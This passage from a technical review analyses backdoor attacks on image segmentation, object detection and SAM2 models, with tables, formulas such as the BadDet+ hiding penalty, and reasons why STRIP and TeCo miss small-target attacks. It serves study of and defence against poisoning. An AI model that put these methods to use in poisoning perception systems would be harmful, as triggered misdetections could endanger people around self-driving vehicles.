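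Poisoning rates also differ. The CIFAR10 tests used rates of up to 1 per cent, low enough that a better mapping could improve the attack considerably, while the BadSeg tests appear to have used 20 per cent.

### Defences that expect one target

Wang and colleagues also tested ordinary all-to-X attacks, without the improved mapping, against six defences. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) and V&B try to train a clean model on poisoned data, IBD and SCALE-UP flag triggered inputs, and Neural Cleanse and fine-pruning repair a finished model. The table gives the ASR that remained on CIFAR10, in per cent, with 5 per cent poisoning:

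| Targets | ABL | V&B | IBD | SCALE-UP | Neural Cleanse | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 12.1 | 6.0 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 86.0 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 46.6 | 90.3 | 79.3 |
| 5 | 78.4 | 58.9 | 43.0 | 53.9 | 86.0 | 71.5 |
| 8 | 81.2 | 85.7 | 51.6 | 68.8 | 87.8 | 47.1 |
| 10 | 79.0 | 85.4 | 72.5 | 73.3 | 86.4 | 5.8 |

ABL flags training images that the network learns unusually fast. With a single target, the network learns poisoned images faster than clean ones, because "anything with a white square is a cat" is an easier rule than telling ten classes apart. With several targets, the network has to recognise the picture before it can apply the attacker's rule, so it no longer learns the poisoned images faster.

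V&B and IBD still stopped the attack when it had two targets, and fine-pruning nearly always stopped it when it had ten, although the researchers conclude that none of the six defences remains effective. With eight targets, fine-pruning left an average ASR of 47.1 per cent with a standard deviation of 40.4 over five runs, so it must have worked well in some runs and badly in others. ABL became effective again at a low poisoning rate of 0.2 per cent, where it cut the ASR of every version of the attack to below 4 per cent.

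The improved mapping helps less under these defences than the paper suggests. The paper reports average gains of 5.7, 10.8, 9.8 and 13.5 points for two, five, eight and ten targets, but these averages match the detailed results only if every case where the new mapping did worse counts as zero. With the losses included, the average gains are 0.1, 8.8, 9.6 and 13.4 points, so the mapping made almost no difference on average with two targets.

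### Four targets for a detector

An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score, and discards boxes whose score is too low. In *BadDet*, Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022) defined four targets for attacks on detectors: inventing an object at the trigger, misclassifying the object beside the trigger, misclassifying every object in the image, and making an object disappear. They tested Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 on VOC and COCO, two collections of everyday photographs with 20 and 80 object classes. Depending on the attack, "person" was the class they invented, assigned or hid.

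| Target | Images poisoned | Trigger width | ASR on VOC | ASR on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invent a person | 10% | 9 pixels | 98% | 95 to 96% |
| Misclassify nearby object | 30% | 29 pixels | 76 to 88% | 59 to 63% |
| Misclassify every object | 30% | 49 pixels | 62 to 76% | 47 to 49% |
| Hide a person | 20% | 29 pixels | 55 to 67% | 57 to 80% |

Inventing a person was the most successful attack, even though it used the smallest trigger and the fewest poisoned images. Chan and colleagues explain that the detector only has to learn what the trigger looks like, whereas to hide a person it must learn that the trigger cancels the person's features. The target was also simple, a box of 30 by 60 pixels centred on the trigger, while a segmentation model would have to draw the person's outline.

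Rarity had the same effect as in the segmentation experiments, where trains were a poor victim class but a good target class. Making the detector report a nonexistent sheep worked 98.7 per cent of the time, but making it miss a real one worked only 37.2 per cent. The second attack poisoned just 1 per cent of the images, though, so the lower poisoning rate could also explain the difference.

Chan and colleagues also trained the detectors on poisoned COCO images and then fine-tuned them on clean VOC images. Invention still worked 92 to 94 per cent of the time and hiding 51 to 63 per cent, but both kinds of misclassification fell below 20 per cent. The researchers suggest that a class such as "tv" covers different objects in the two datasets, so the detector's features for it change and the class swap it learned no longer works.

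In an attack on every object, the trigger's position during training can matter more than the choice of target. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *DETOUR*, trained DETR, a transformer-based detector, to call everything a person when a patch was in the top left corner. When they moved the patch across the whole image, ASR averaged only about 4 per cent. DETOUR instead trains with a photographed mug at several positions, sizes and angles. BadDet's earlier attack on every object worked almost as well with random positions in both training and testing (59 per cent) as with a fixed corner (62 per cent).

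### Older attacks retested

Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, found that earlier attacks were weaker than their published scores suggested. Some earlier papers had measured disappearance by the fall in mean average precision (mAP), the standard accuracy score for detectors, but duplicate and misplaced boxes also lower mAP. The retest counted individual objects instead. These are its results on COCO, in per cent:

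| Measure | FCOS | Faster R-CNN | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects hidden, older method | 35.1 | 39.7 | 97.4 |
| Objects hidden, BadDet+ | 97.0 | 98.5 | 97.6 |
| Target label found, BadDet | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.3 |
| True label still found, BadDet | 75.9 | 44.7 | 58.3 |
| Target label found, BadDet+ | 99.3 | 99.5 | 97.3 |
| True label still found, BadDet+ | 2.8 | 3.2 | 1.5 |

The older method for hiding objects deletes their boxes from the training labels. It worked well on DINO but poorly on the other two detectors, and raising the poisoning rate helped little unless it also badly damaged clean accuracy. BadDet's misclassification attack often failed to remove the true label. FCOS detected the false label on 99.5 per cent of the objects and the true label on 75.9 per cent, so at least 75 per cent had both. A self-driving car could still brake for a pedestrian that the detector had also labelled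 as a traffic cone.

BadDet+ assumes that the attacker controls training and can add a penalty for each box that overlaps a triggered object:

penalty = −log[1 − σ(z − τ)], with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Here z is the box's raw score for the object's true class and τ is a threshold. The penalty rises from 0.05 when z is 3 below τ to 0.69 at τ and 3.05 when z is 3 above it. Training therefore lowers the true class's score. The altered training labels determine whether the attacker's label or nothing replaces the true label.

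Dunnett and colleagues count an object as hidden when the detector no longer finds its true class, so a bus labelled as a truck would count. On photographs of real traffic signs with physical triggers, BadDet+ hid 60 to 85 per cent of the signs. Dunnett and colleagues didn't redesign the invention attack because they considered existing methods good enough.

### A flood of boxes or none

In *Detector Collapse*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of disabling a detector completely. SPONGE floods the output with false boxes, and BLINDING makes the detector treat everything as background. The attacker controls training and leaves the labels unchanged. The main tests used still photographs from COCO and VOC, although the later BadVSFM preprint describes the work as an attack on video detection.

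For SPONGE, a special loss raises the probability that each region contains an object and shrinks the boxes. Detectors normally remove boxes that overlap a higher-scoring one, so smaller boxes are more likely to survive. BLINDING lowers the probability of an object and makes the class predictions less certain. The table gives mAP on triggered images, out of 100:

| Detector and dataset | No backdoor | Flood | Blindness |
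|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 33.2 | 0.4 | 6.6 |
| Faster R-CNN, VOC | 46.6 | 0.6 | 11.1 |
| YOLOv5, COCO | 32.6 | 2.1 | 8.5 |
| YOLOv5, VOC | 50.3 | 3.6 | 13.5 |

The flood lowered mAP more in every test, but the larger drop doesn't make it the more dangerous target. Suppose there are ten pedestrians. A nearly blind detector that finds one and draws no false boxes has an average precision of about 0.1. A flooded detector that finds all ten, mixed with 990 equally confident false boxes, scores about 0.01. Its score is ten times lower, although only the nearly blind detector misses any pedestrians.

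Flooding also slows the detector, which has to compare many more boxes to remove duplicates. On an RTX 4090 graphics card, YOLOv5 took 5.1 milliseconds to process a normal COCO image and 114.3 milliseconds to process a flooded one. A semantic segmentation model always produces one label per pixel, so an attacker can't flood its output this way.

### Choosing the target at run time

In all the attacks described so far, the attacker fixes the target before training. Lu, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *AnywhereDoor*, trained a detector together with a second network that generates a different trigger for each target. The attacker can decide for each image whether to make the detector miss objects, misclassify them or report ones that aren't there. The trigger is a faint pattern tiled across the whole image, so the attacker needs access to the digital input.

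For VOC's 20 classes, the researchers count 384 possible targets, most of them swaps of one class for another. Instead of learning each one separately, the trigger generator combines a removal pattern with a generation pattern. To turn a person into a bus, it combines "remove person" with "generate bus". The detector then needs to learn only 21 patterns of each kind and how they combine. The ASR, in per cent, still varied widely:

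| Target | Faster R-CNN, VOC | DETR, VOC | YOLOv3, VOC | Faster R-CNN, COCO | DETR, COCO | YOLOv3, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove everything | 97.5 | 96.6 | 99.9 | 97.1 | 94.9 | 96.5 |
| Remove one class | 86.2 | 91.1 | 97.5 | 54.1 | 55.5 | 54.7 |
| Mislabel everything | 97.8 | 99.6 | 95.6 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 79.6 |
| Turn one class into another | 80.6 | 83.0 | 52.2 | 58.0 | 59.6 | 31.4 |
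| Invent objects | 88.8 | 98.3 | 50.7 | 98.1 | 99.3 | 49.0 |

In all six tests, removing every object was easier than removing one class, by as much as 43 points on COCO. As with the all-to-X attacks, a target is harder for the network to learn when it depends on which objects are present.

In AnywhereDoor, invention beat complete removal in only three of the six tests, so its clear lead in BadDet doesn't carry over. The AnywhereDoor attacker has more control over training than the BadDet attacker, and the invented objects are shifted copies of real ones, whereas BadDet's are a fixed box around a small trigger. BadDet+ shows that an attacker who controls training can hide objects reliably. Invention's advantage may therefore matter most to an attacker who can only supply poisoned data.

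Damage to a detector also makes object removal look more successful than it is. When Lu and colleagues pruned the backdoored Faster R-CNN, its mAP on clean images fell from 53.1 to 18.3. The ASR was then 61.1 per cent for complete removal but only 13.1 per cent for invention. A detector this inaccurate misses many objects even without a trigger, so some of the measured removals probably had nothing to do with the backdoor.

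### Where boxes and masks differ

Dunnett and colleagues point out that for most detectors, making an object disappear is a kind of misclassification in which the target class is "background". This looks much like erasing a car from a segmentation model's output by labelling its pixels as road, but the attacker's task is different.

Suppose a detector reports boxes with confidence above 0.5, and the trigger lowers its confidence in a pedestrian from 0.75 to 0.45. The box disappears, even if no other class scores higher. If a semantic segmentation model's probability for "person" at a pixel falls by the same amount, with road at 0.35 and sidewalk at 0.20, the model still labels that pixel person. To erase the whole figure, the attacker has to raise another class above person at nearly every pixel.

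The confidence threshold also affects the comparison between hiding objects and inventing them. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 would remove some detections of both real and invented objects, so the ASR would rise for disappearance and fall for invention with no change to the backdoor. In BadDet the cutoff probably made little difference to disappearance, because the hidden boxes had an average confidence below 0.22. It could matter more in the AnywhereDoor tests of YOLOv3, where the model lost objects easily but invented them only half the time. Low confidence scores throughout would produce that pattern, though the ASRs alone can't confirm that they were the cause.

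The BadDet retest showed that a detector can also give one object two labels. A semantic segmentation model gives each pixel only one label, so relabeling a car as a person always removes the car label from the affected pixels.

An empty mask in SAM2 is more like a missing bounding box in an object detector than a wrong label, since the attacker doesn't have to choose a replacement class. But a detector takes no prompt, so its attacker doesn't have to override a user's click or box on the object.

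## What the target costs in clean accuracy and concealment

The choice of target strongly affects how suspicious the altered labels and the forced output look. Its effect on clean accuracy is less certain, because most of the evidence comes from single training runs.

### Clean accuracy in the BadSeg experiments

For BadSeg, Zhang and colleagues trained three networks on BDD100K with and without a backdoor. The table gives the mean IoU (mIoU) on clean images, out of 100:

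| Change | ConvNeXt-T | PSPNet | DeepLabV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 63.2 | 58.9 | 60.6 |
| Car to person | 62.7 | 50.5 | 57.4 |
| Car to road | 63.1 | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Road to car | 62.6 | 49.8 | 58.7 |
| Sidewalk to road | 62.8 | 49.1 | 57.4 |

The paper describes all the backdoored results as comparable to the clean ones. That is fair for ConvNeXt-T, which lost at most 0.6 points. When cars were turned into each of the eleven background classes on that network, the clean mIoU ranged from 61.5 to 64.2, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and four of the eleven backdoored models scored higher than the clean model. The differences between the four directions are too small to rank them.

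The description doesn't fit PSPNet, which lost 8.4 to 9.8 points in three of the four directions. If accuracy on one of the 19 classes fell to zero, the mean would drop by at most 5.3 points, so at least two classes must have got worse. The loss for sidewalk to road is as large as if three classes of average accuracy had fallen to zero.

The choice of target may not have caused PSPNet's large losses. DeepLabV3 lost only 1.9 to 3.2 points, and its smallest loss was for road to car, one of the directions in which PSPNet lost a lot. Some of the PSPNet runs may have failed to learn a few rare classes. Repeated runs and a score for each class would show whether this happened, but the preprint includes neither.

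In 2021, Li and colleagues found a clearer effect of the target. Their all-wall models with an object trigger lost far more accuracy than the palm-tree models. Abbasi and colleagues give no scores for clean models, so their ConSeg results can't be added to this comparison. ConSeg's mIoU is on average 1.0 point lower than that of simple relabelling with the same victim and target, but the individual differences range from 8.9 points lower to 4.3 points higher.

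### Hidden damage to the victim class

The victim class seems to matter more for clean accuracy than the class that replaces it. With ConvNeXt-T and road as the target, clean mIoU was 63.1 when the victims were cars and averaged 61.1 when they were one of the other seven object classes. Zhang and colleagues call clean performance essentially unchanged in these tests, but if the 2-point drop all came from one class, that class would have lost about 40 points.

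Their figures allow a rough check. Let u be the victim class's IoU on clean images. Clean benign accuracy (CBA) averages all 19 classes, and poisoned benign accuracy (PBA) averages the other 18 on triggered images. If the trigger leaves those 18 alone, then

u = 19 × CBA − 18 × PBA.

| Victim turned into road | CBA | PBA | Estimated IoU of the victim class on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| car | 0.631 | 0.628 | 0.68 |
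| bus | 0.616 | 0.622 | 0.52 |
| motorcycle | 0.613 | 0.624 | 0.41 |
| truck | 0.615 | 0.632 | 0.31 |
| train | 0.619 | 0.653 | 0.00 |
| person | 0.608 | 0.642 | −0.02 |
| bicycle | 0.594 | 0.629 | −0.03 |
| rider | 0.615 | 0.652 | −0.04 |

An IoU can't be negative, so the assumption is slightly wrong, and the true values could be a few tenths higher. Even so, the estimates suggest that some of these models segment people, bicycles and riders poorly without a trigger. Trains may have been hard for the clean network too.

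The poisoning itself could explain the damage. If most of the training images that contain bicycles have the trigger added and the bicycles labelled "road", few correctly labelled bicycles remain, and the network may learn to treat bicycles as road with or without the trigger. The attack would then score well on triggered images even though the trigger made little difference. Checking the accuracy for each class would reveal that the network misses bicycles.

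### Clean accuracy in SAM2

In the BadVSFM experiments, the two targets differ more. The table gives Zhang and colleagues' results on clean DAVIS frames, with mIoU first and J&F, the average of overlap and outline accuracy, second:

| Model | Point prompt | Box prompt | Mask prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.642 / 0.526 | 0.902 / 0.729 | 0.909 / 0.740 |
| Empty-mask backdoor | 0.556 / 0.377 | 0.852 / 0.586 | 0.895 / 0.643 |
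| Circle backdoor | 0.506 / 0.291 | 0.789 / 0.439 | 0.892 / 0.640 |
| Ordinary poisoning, backdoor failed | 0.425 / 0.256 | 0.781 / 0.455 | 0.887 / 0.628 |

With mask prompts, clean performance is almost equal for the two targets. With point prompts, J&F fell by 28 per cent for the empty mask and 45 per cent for the circle. Zhang and colleagues describe clean performance as stable for both targets, but few users would consider it stable with point prompts.

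The last row shows that the target doesn't cause all of the lost accuracy. Ordinary poisoning almost never produced the empty mask, yet it damaged the model more than either successful backdoor in every column but one. Fine-tuning on a small dataset may have caused much of the damage. BadVSFM includes training losses that keep clean outputs close to those of a reference model, which would explain why it did less damage.

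Separating these causes requires a comparison with a model fine-tuned in the same way on clean data. The researchers trained one, but the preprint doesn't make clear whether the "clean" row is that model or Meta's original SAM2.

The gap between the empty mask and the circle is also less certain for some measures than for others. With point prompts, the circle's mIoU is 0.050 lower. But when Zhang and colleagues tested the empty mask with several loss weights, including the defaults, its mIoU was only 0.51 to 0.53, barely above the circle's 0.506. The gap in J&F is more convincing, because the empty mask scored 0.35 to 0.39 in the same test, compared with 0.291 for the circle. With box prompts, the empty mask's mIoU stayed between 0.839 and 0.854 wherever they put the trigger, well above the circle's 0.789.

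Because J&F is an average, the outline score F can be recovered as 2 × J&F − mIoU:

| Model | Point prompt | Box prompt | Mask prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Empty-mask backdoor | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Circle backdoor | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.39 |

With a box prompt, the circle model still covers roughly the right area on clean frames. It may also get nearly all of the outline wrong, but the preprint's formula for F is faulty, so it is unclear whether the evaluation code measured outlines. If it did, a user who zoomed in on the edges would be more likely to notice the circle backdoor than one who only checked the overlap.

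The damage probably starts in stage 1, which changes the image encoder and is the same for both targets. After stage 1, J&F with boxes was 0.420. Stage 2 raised it to 0.586 with the empty mask but only to 0.439 with the circle. Stage 1 had already produced most of the empty masks, so stage 2 could mainly restore the decoder's normal behaviour on clean frames. With the circle, the decoder had to learn the new shape at the same time.

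The clean baseline looks unreliable. On the LVOS videos with box prompts, clean SAM2 had an mIoU of 0.607 and the backdoored model 0.875, but a backdoor shouldn't improve segmentation by 27 points. On DAVIS with points, fine-tuning the backdoored model on clean data raised its mIoU to 0.784, compared with 0.642 for the clean model. Both targets might reduce clean accuracy by more than the table suggests if the comparison were with a well-tuned clean model.

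### Three meanings of stealth

Li and colleagues name effectiveness and stealthiness as the attacker's two main goals, but researchers use "stealth" to mean at least three things: a trigger that people overlook in the image, altered labels that look correct to someone checking the training set, and an output that looks believable when the trigger is present.

An attack can conceal its trigger, its labels or its output without concealing the others. A wall that was already in the photograph cannot be spotted as a forged trigger, but if the target labels the whole scene as wall, the labels and the output are obviously wrong. If a bright sticker makes one distant car disappear from the output, anyone can see the sticker, but the output may look normal.

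An attacker who uploads poisoned images needs plausible labels, but the BadVSFM attacker does not, because they publish only the finished weights. Both attackers need the model's output to go unquestioned long enough to do harm.

### What the image-similarity scores measure

BadSeg's evidence for stealth consists of three scores that compare an image with its triggered copy. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) rises as the mean squared difference between their pixels falls. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows and averages the results. In its standard form, the score for windows a and b is

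SSIM = (2μₐμ_b + c₁)(2σₐ_b + c₂) / [(μₐ² + μ_b² + c₁)(σₐ² + σ_b² + c₂)],

where μ is a window's mean brightness, σ² its variance, σₐ_b the covariance of the two windows, and c₁ and c₂ small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1. Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) passes both images through a neural network and measures how far apart their internal features are, as an approximation of how different they look to people. Identical images score 0.

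| Attack | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car to person | 40.1 | 0.995 | 0.0035 |
| Car to road | 40.4 | 0.995 | 0.0030 |
| Road to car | 35.0 | 0.987 | 0.0167 |
| Sidewalk to road | 37.4 | 0.994 | 0.0044 |
| One car to road | 52.3 | 0.999 | 0.0008 |
| Red cars only | 42.7 | 0.995 | 0.0154 |
| Influencer attack, for comparison | 24.5 | 0.987 | 0.0426 |

None of the three formulas includes the labels or the model's output. The scores vary by direction because the attacks use triggers that differ in size, number and opacity. The attack that erases cars and the attack that turns them into people both put a trigger on the car, and their scores are almost identical.

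The concealment scores sometimes rank the attacks differently. The attack on red cars has a better PSNR than ordinary erasure, but its LPIPS is five times worse. By SSIM, the attack that invents a car is no better concealed than the Influencer attack with its Hello Kitty picture.

A trigger that is easy to see can also get high scores. Suppose a car is 160 pixels wide in a frame of 1,280 by 720 pixels. A BadSeg trigger one-eighth as wide as the car would be a disc 20 pixels across, covering 0.034 per cent of the frame. At an opacity of 0.4, a white disc on black paint changes each pixel it covers by 102 out of 255 levels, which is easy to see. The mean squared difference over the frame is 0.00034 × 102² ≈ 3.5, and the PSNR is 42.6. Changing every pixel in the frame by about 1.9 levels, which nobody would notice, would give the same PSNR.

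SSIM has the same weakness because it is averaged over the whole picture. If the windows that touch the trigger cover 0.1 per cent of the picture and all score zero, the average is still 0.999. Zhang and colleagues call the triggered images in the one-car attack visually indistinguishable from clean ones, but they didn't test this with human viewers.

Ordinary erasure may put a trigger on every car, since its PSNR is 11.8 decibels lower than the one-car attack's, which makes its mean squared difference about 15 times larger. If both attacks put one similar trigger on one car, the two values should be close. However, the one-car attack may also have favoured smaller cars, which could raise its PSNR.

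Scores of this kind can rank a suspicious trigger above one that looks natural. A wall that was already in the scene changes no pixels, so its PSNR is infinite. But a motorcycle that the attacker pastes into the picture, as in ConSeg, might change 400 of the image's 65,536 pixels by 60 levels each. Its PSNR would be 34.7, worse than the white disc's, although a motorcycle in a street is much less suspicious. People who inspect a dataset don't have the original image to compare, so they judge whether the picture looks odd, which none of these scores measures.

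### Would the labels pass inspection?

A scene labelled entirely as wall or road is the easiest altered label to find, because a short program could flag every label map that contains only one class. The fixed road scene that Li and colleagues used would pass this test because it looks like an ordinary street. But it doesn't match the photographs it labels, and a search for exact duplicates would find it because the same map appears repeatedly.

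A circle has the second problem too, since real objects rarely produce the same perfect disc in the same position in unrelated videos. An empty mask is harder to judge because it is the correct label whenever the object is out of sight, so the reviewer has to look at the frame as well. Empty masks also make it harder to poison a promptable model through its data, because training programs usually generate the click or box from the labelled mask, and an empty mask has no object to click or draw a box around. The attacker would probably have to keep the correct mask in the first frame and empty the later ones, which makes the object vanish from the labels while it is still in view.

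When the attack erases a single car, the label map looks normal on its own. A reviewer has to compare it with the image to notice that a visible car is labeled "road", and could easily mistake the error on a small car for an annotator's oversight.

The number of images a reviewer must check depends heavily on this. If r is the poisoning rate and q is the chance that the reviewer notices an altered label, the chance of catching at least one in n random images is

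1 − (1 − rq)ⁿ.

With 5 per cent poisoning, a reviewer who always recognises a wholly relabelled scene must check 59 images for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. If the attack instead erases cars and the reviewer notices only one erasure in ten (an invented figure), the number rises to about 600. At 20 per cent poisoning, the numbers fall to 14 and about 150.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that label changes are harder to notice between classes with similar features. This may hold for sidewalk and road, which annotators could plausibly confuse at the edges. But similarity inside a network is a poor guide to what a person would overlook. Cars and roads are the second-closest pair on ConvNeXt-T, yet no annotator would confuse them.

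Some methods that strengthen an attack also make its labels more suspicious. ConSeg scatters 20 pixels with other labels across the victim. Annotators draw regions, so isolated pixels would be unusual. The long-range Influencer attack relabels 50,000 pixels at random, which would appear as noise across the label map. Abbasi and colleagues acknowledge that attacks with natural triggers often leave noticeable patterns in the masks, even when the image looks normal.

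Abbasi and colleagues also ran the only test in the three preprints that resembles an inspection, asking ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini whether training samples showed signs of a backdoor. The chatbots flagged 80, 60 and 100 per cent of the Influencer samples respectively, and none from ConSeg or simple relabelling. The natural triggers are a likelier explanation for ConSeg's result than its scattered labels, which the researchers credit, because simple relabelling has no scattered labels and was not flagged either.

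The preprint doesn't report how many samples the chatbots were given, whether those included the masks, or how often the chatbots flagged clean samples. If they were given only the images, the test measured how conspicuous the triggers were. None of the BadSeg, ConSeg and BadVSFM preprints includes a study with human reviewers or an audit of the altered labels. A useful study would show reviewers each image with its labels overlaid, mix in clean images with ordinary annotation errors, and compare detection rates by target.

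### Would the output look believable?

An empty mask is suspicious to someone who has just clicked on a visible object. They would probably click again, get the same result, and conclude that the model was poor or broken. In an unmonitored automated system, an empty mask could mean that no object was there. A circular mask on a street scene would look wrong to anyone who saw it, especially if it stayed in place while the object moved. It might be more convincing in a medical image, because some lesions and cells are round.

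An output that labels every pixel of a street scene as road has no sky, buildings or cars, so even a crude check would reject it. The fixed road scene would pass that check on a single frame, but it wouldn't change as the vehicle moved.

Erasing one car is the hardest of these to notice in a single frame, because the rest of the label map stays correct. Brosch and Maag (2026), in *RePAIR*, describe an idealised attack as moving an amount of probability ξ from the victim class to the target class at each pixel. If p_v and p_t are the original probabilities of the two classes, the target overtakes the victim once

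ξ > (p_v − p_t)/2.

Suppose a model gives a pixel a probability of 0.80 for car and 0.15 for road. If an attack moves 0.33 from car to road, the probabilities become 0.47 and 0.48, and the label changes to road. Someone who sees only the label map can't tell this pixel from one where the model is certain. A confidence map would show an uncertain patch in the shape of the car, unless the attack moved much more probability than it needed to change the label.

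A hidden car may be easier to notice over a series of images than in a single one. The BadSeg trigger shrinks with the car and would be only 5 pixels across on a car 40 pixels wide. If the network can't detect a trigger that small, the car will appear normally in the output while it is far away and vanish as it gets closer. A tracking system could flag that, and a radar or laser sensor would still detect the car. Zhang and colleagues tested only single images, so their results don't show how the output changes as a car approaches.

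Turning cars into people should look stranger than turning them into road, because the output then contains people the size and shape of cars. It also seems to disturb the rest of the scene more, since PBA was 1.8 to 3.3 points below CBA when cars became people and 0.3 to 0.8 points below when they became road. Both comparisons leave out cars, so the omission affects them in the same way.

Errors around the edges of the car could explain the difference. Suppose the false label spills onto 1,000 pixels outside the car. If the label is "person" and the scene has 5,000 pixels of real people, which the model otherwise segments perfectly, the IoU for people falls to 0.83. If the label is "road" and the scene has 300,000 pixels of real road, the IoU for road stays above 0.99.

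## Detecting poisoned images

A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still spot the images that would activate it. Some detectors check each image as it reaches the trained model, while others search the training set. Researchers have mostly tested segmentation backdoors with detectors from image classification, where a trigger changes the model's whole answer, whereas a segmentation attack that erases one car leaves most of the output unchanged.

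### Predictions that stay the same

A classic backdoor's trigger produces the attacker's label whatever else the picture shows, so that label should survive even heavy changes to the picture. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses this to detect poisoned images. It blends copies of an incoming image with randomly chosen clean images and runs the model on each blend. When Gao and colleagues blended a handwritten 8 with other digits, the model gave various answers. When the 8 carried the trigger, the model always answered 7, the attacker's target.

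STRIP measures this variety as entropy,

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ,

where pₖ is the probability of class k. If the predictions are split evenly between two classes, H is 1, and if they all agree, H is 0. The detector flags images with unusually low entropy. With a threshold meant to reject 1 per cent of clean images, it missed fewer than 1 per cent of triggered ones overall on three sets of small pictures.

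Zhang and colleagues applied STRIP to BadSeg by calculating the entropy at each pixel and combining the values into one score for the image. They don't give the formula, but an average is the obvious choice, and it weakens the effect of a change confined to a small part of the image. For example, if the trigger erases cars covering 3 per cent of the image and lowers the entropy of those pixels from 0.50 to 0.05, the average falls by only 0.03 × 0.45 = 0.0135.

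Clean images differ from one another by much more than that. In the table below, the average entropy of clean images follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the threshold flags 5 per cent of clean images. These values and the areas are invented.

| Target output | Pixels altered | Fall in average entropy | Triggered images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One distant car erased | 0.1% | 0.00045 | 5% |
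| Several cars erased | 3% | 0.0135 | 8% |
| Sidewalk relabelled | 10% | 0.045 | 23% |
| Whole scene relabelled | 100% | 0.45 | 100% |

By this reasoning, STRIP should easily detect the attack that labels every pixel as wall, but almost never detect one that erases a single distant car.

Another problem besides dilution is that low entropy is normal for road. Road fills the bottom of most street scenes, so when two scenes are blended, the model's predictions there often stay just as confident. An erased car that is confidently labelled as road therefore doesn't stand out.

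### Uneven damage from corruption

Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced a detector called TeCo in *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*. They noticed that image corruptions such as noise, blur and fog lowered a backdoored classifier's accuracy on clean images at similar rates. On triggered images, the backdoor withstood some corruptions easily but failed quickly under others.

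TeCo applies 15 kinds of corruption to an image, each at five levels of severity. For each kind, it records the lowest level that changes the model's label, or 6 if no level does. The score is the standard deviation of these 15 numbers. With five corruptions instead of 15, a clean image might give 3, 3, 4, 3 and 4, with a standard deviation of 0.49. A triggered image might give 1, 6, 2, 6 and 6, with a standard deviation of 2.23.

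TeCo needs only the model's final labels, whereas STRIP also needs the model's probabilities and some clean images. But TeCo can require running the model up to 75 extra times per image, which would be a heavy computing load for a car's camera system.

Corrupting a street scene nearly always changes at least a few pixel labels, so the BadSeg tests needed a different rule for when a prediction has changed. Zhang and colleagues describe two. In the appendix, a prediction counts as broken when the mIoU between the masks before and after corruption falls below a threshold, and TeCo flags images that break at very different levels of corruption. In the main text, TeCo flags an image if its mIoU drops too far. This second rule measures how fragile an image is rather than how uneven its robustness is, so a dark photograph with no trigger could easily be flagged. It is unclear from the preprint which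 rule produced the results.

### STRIP and TeCo on four kinds of target

The table shows the shares of poisoned and clean images that each detector flagged in the BadSeg tests, with TeCo at its most sensitive setting. The shares for clean images are calculated from the other reported scores.

| Change | STRIP: poisoned / clean | STRIP: reported AUC | TeCo: poisoned / clean | TeCo: reported AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
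| Car to person | 11% / 25% | 0.43 | 17% / 17% | 0.50 |
| Car to road | 9% / 8% | 0.50 | 38% / 16% | 0.61 |
| Road to car | 10% / 6% | 0.52 | 12% / 15% | 0.48 |
| Sidewalk to road | 4% / 6% | 0.49 | 14% / 17% | 0.49 |

The area under the curve (AUC) is normally the probability that the detector scores a random poisoned image as more suspicious than a random clean one. It covers every threshold, so moving the threshold can't change it. Yet TeCo's reported AUC for car to road drops from 0.61 to 0.52 and then 0.50 as the threshold rises. The reported values match a simpler measure, the average of the share of poisoned images flagged and the share of clean images passed. At the lowest threshold, that is (0.38 + 0.84)/2 = 0.61. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, the true AUC would be about 0.69.

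Even that would be of little use on the road. At the rates in the table, if 10 of 10,000 frames contained the trigger, TeCo would catch about four of them and raise more than 1,600 false alarms.

At its strictest setting, three standard deviations above the mean score, TeCo flagged no images. That threshold may have been impossible to reach. If the severities run from 1 to 6, an image's score, which is the standard deviation of its severities, can't exceed 2.5. If the scores had a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6 (invented figures), the threshold would be 2.8, above that maximum.

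TeCo's better result for erased cars may come from using mIoU, which counts each class equally however few pixels it has. Suppose the triggered output has seven classes, and road covers 40 per cent of the image, including 3 per cent that is really cars. If a corruption disables the trigger and changes nothing else, the cars return. The IoU is then 0 for car, 0.925 for road and 1 for the other six classes, so a change to 3 per cent of the pixels lowers the mIoU from 1 to 0.87.

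But by the same argument, TeCo should also detect cars turned into people, because the mIoU would fall further, to 0.78, if real people cover 1 per cent of the image. Yet TeCo did no better than guessing on that attack. Blur and noise may hide the effect, since they also make a network miss small objects such as poles and traffic signs.

STRIP's result for car to person is also odd because it flagged clean images more than twice as often as poisoned ones. The attack may make the output less stable, while STRIP flags images whose output is unusually stable. A network trained to label a car-shaped region in the middle of a road as a person could well switch between the two classes when another image is blended in.

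The choice of images could also have affected these results. Zhang and colleagues report testing STRIP on 250 clean and 250 poisoned images, but the scores fit 233 poisoned images for both attacks on cars, 203 for invented cars and 168 for sidewalks. Images without a suitable victim were probably left unaltered and counted as clean. If so, about half of the "clean" images in the sidewalk test had no sidewalk, and many may have been simple motorway scenes. Testing each image with and without its trigger would remove this difference between the scenes in the two sets.

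### Unusual features

Beatrix looks inside the network instead of at its output. A network represents an image as a stack of feature maps, each of which responds to some pattern at every position. Beatrix calculates how strongly the maps respond together, using sums of the form

G_ab = Σ f_a(i) f_b(i),

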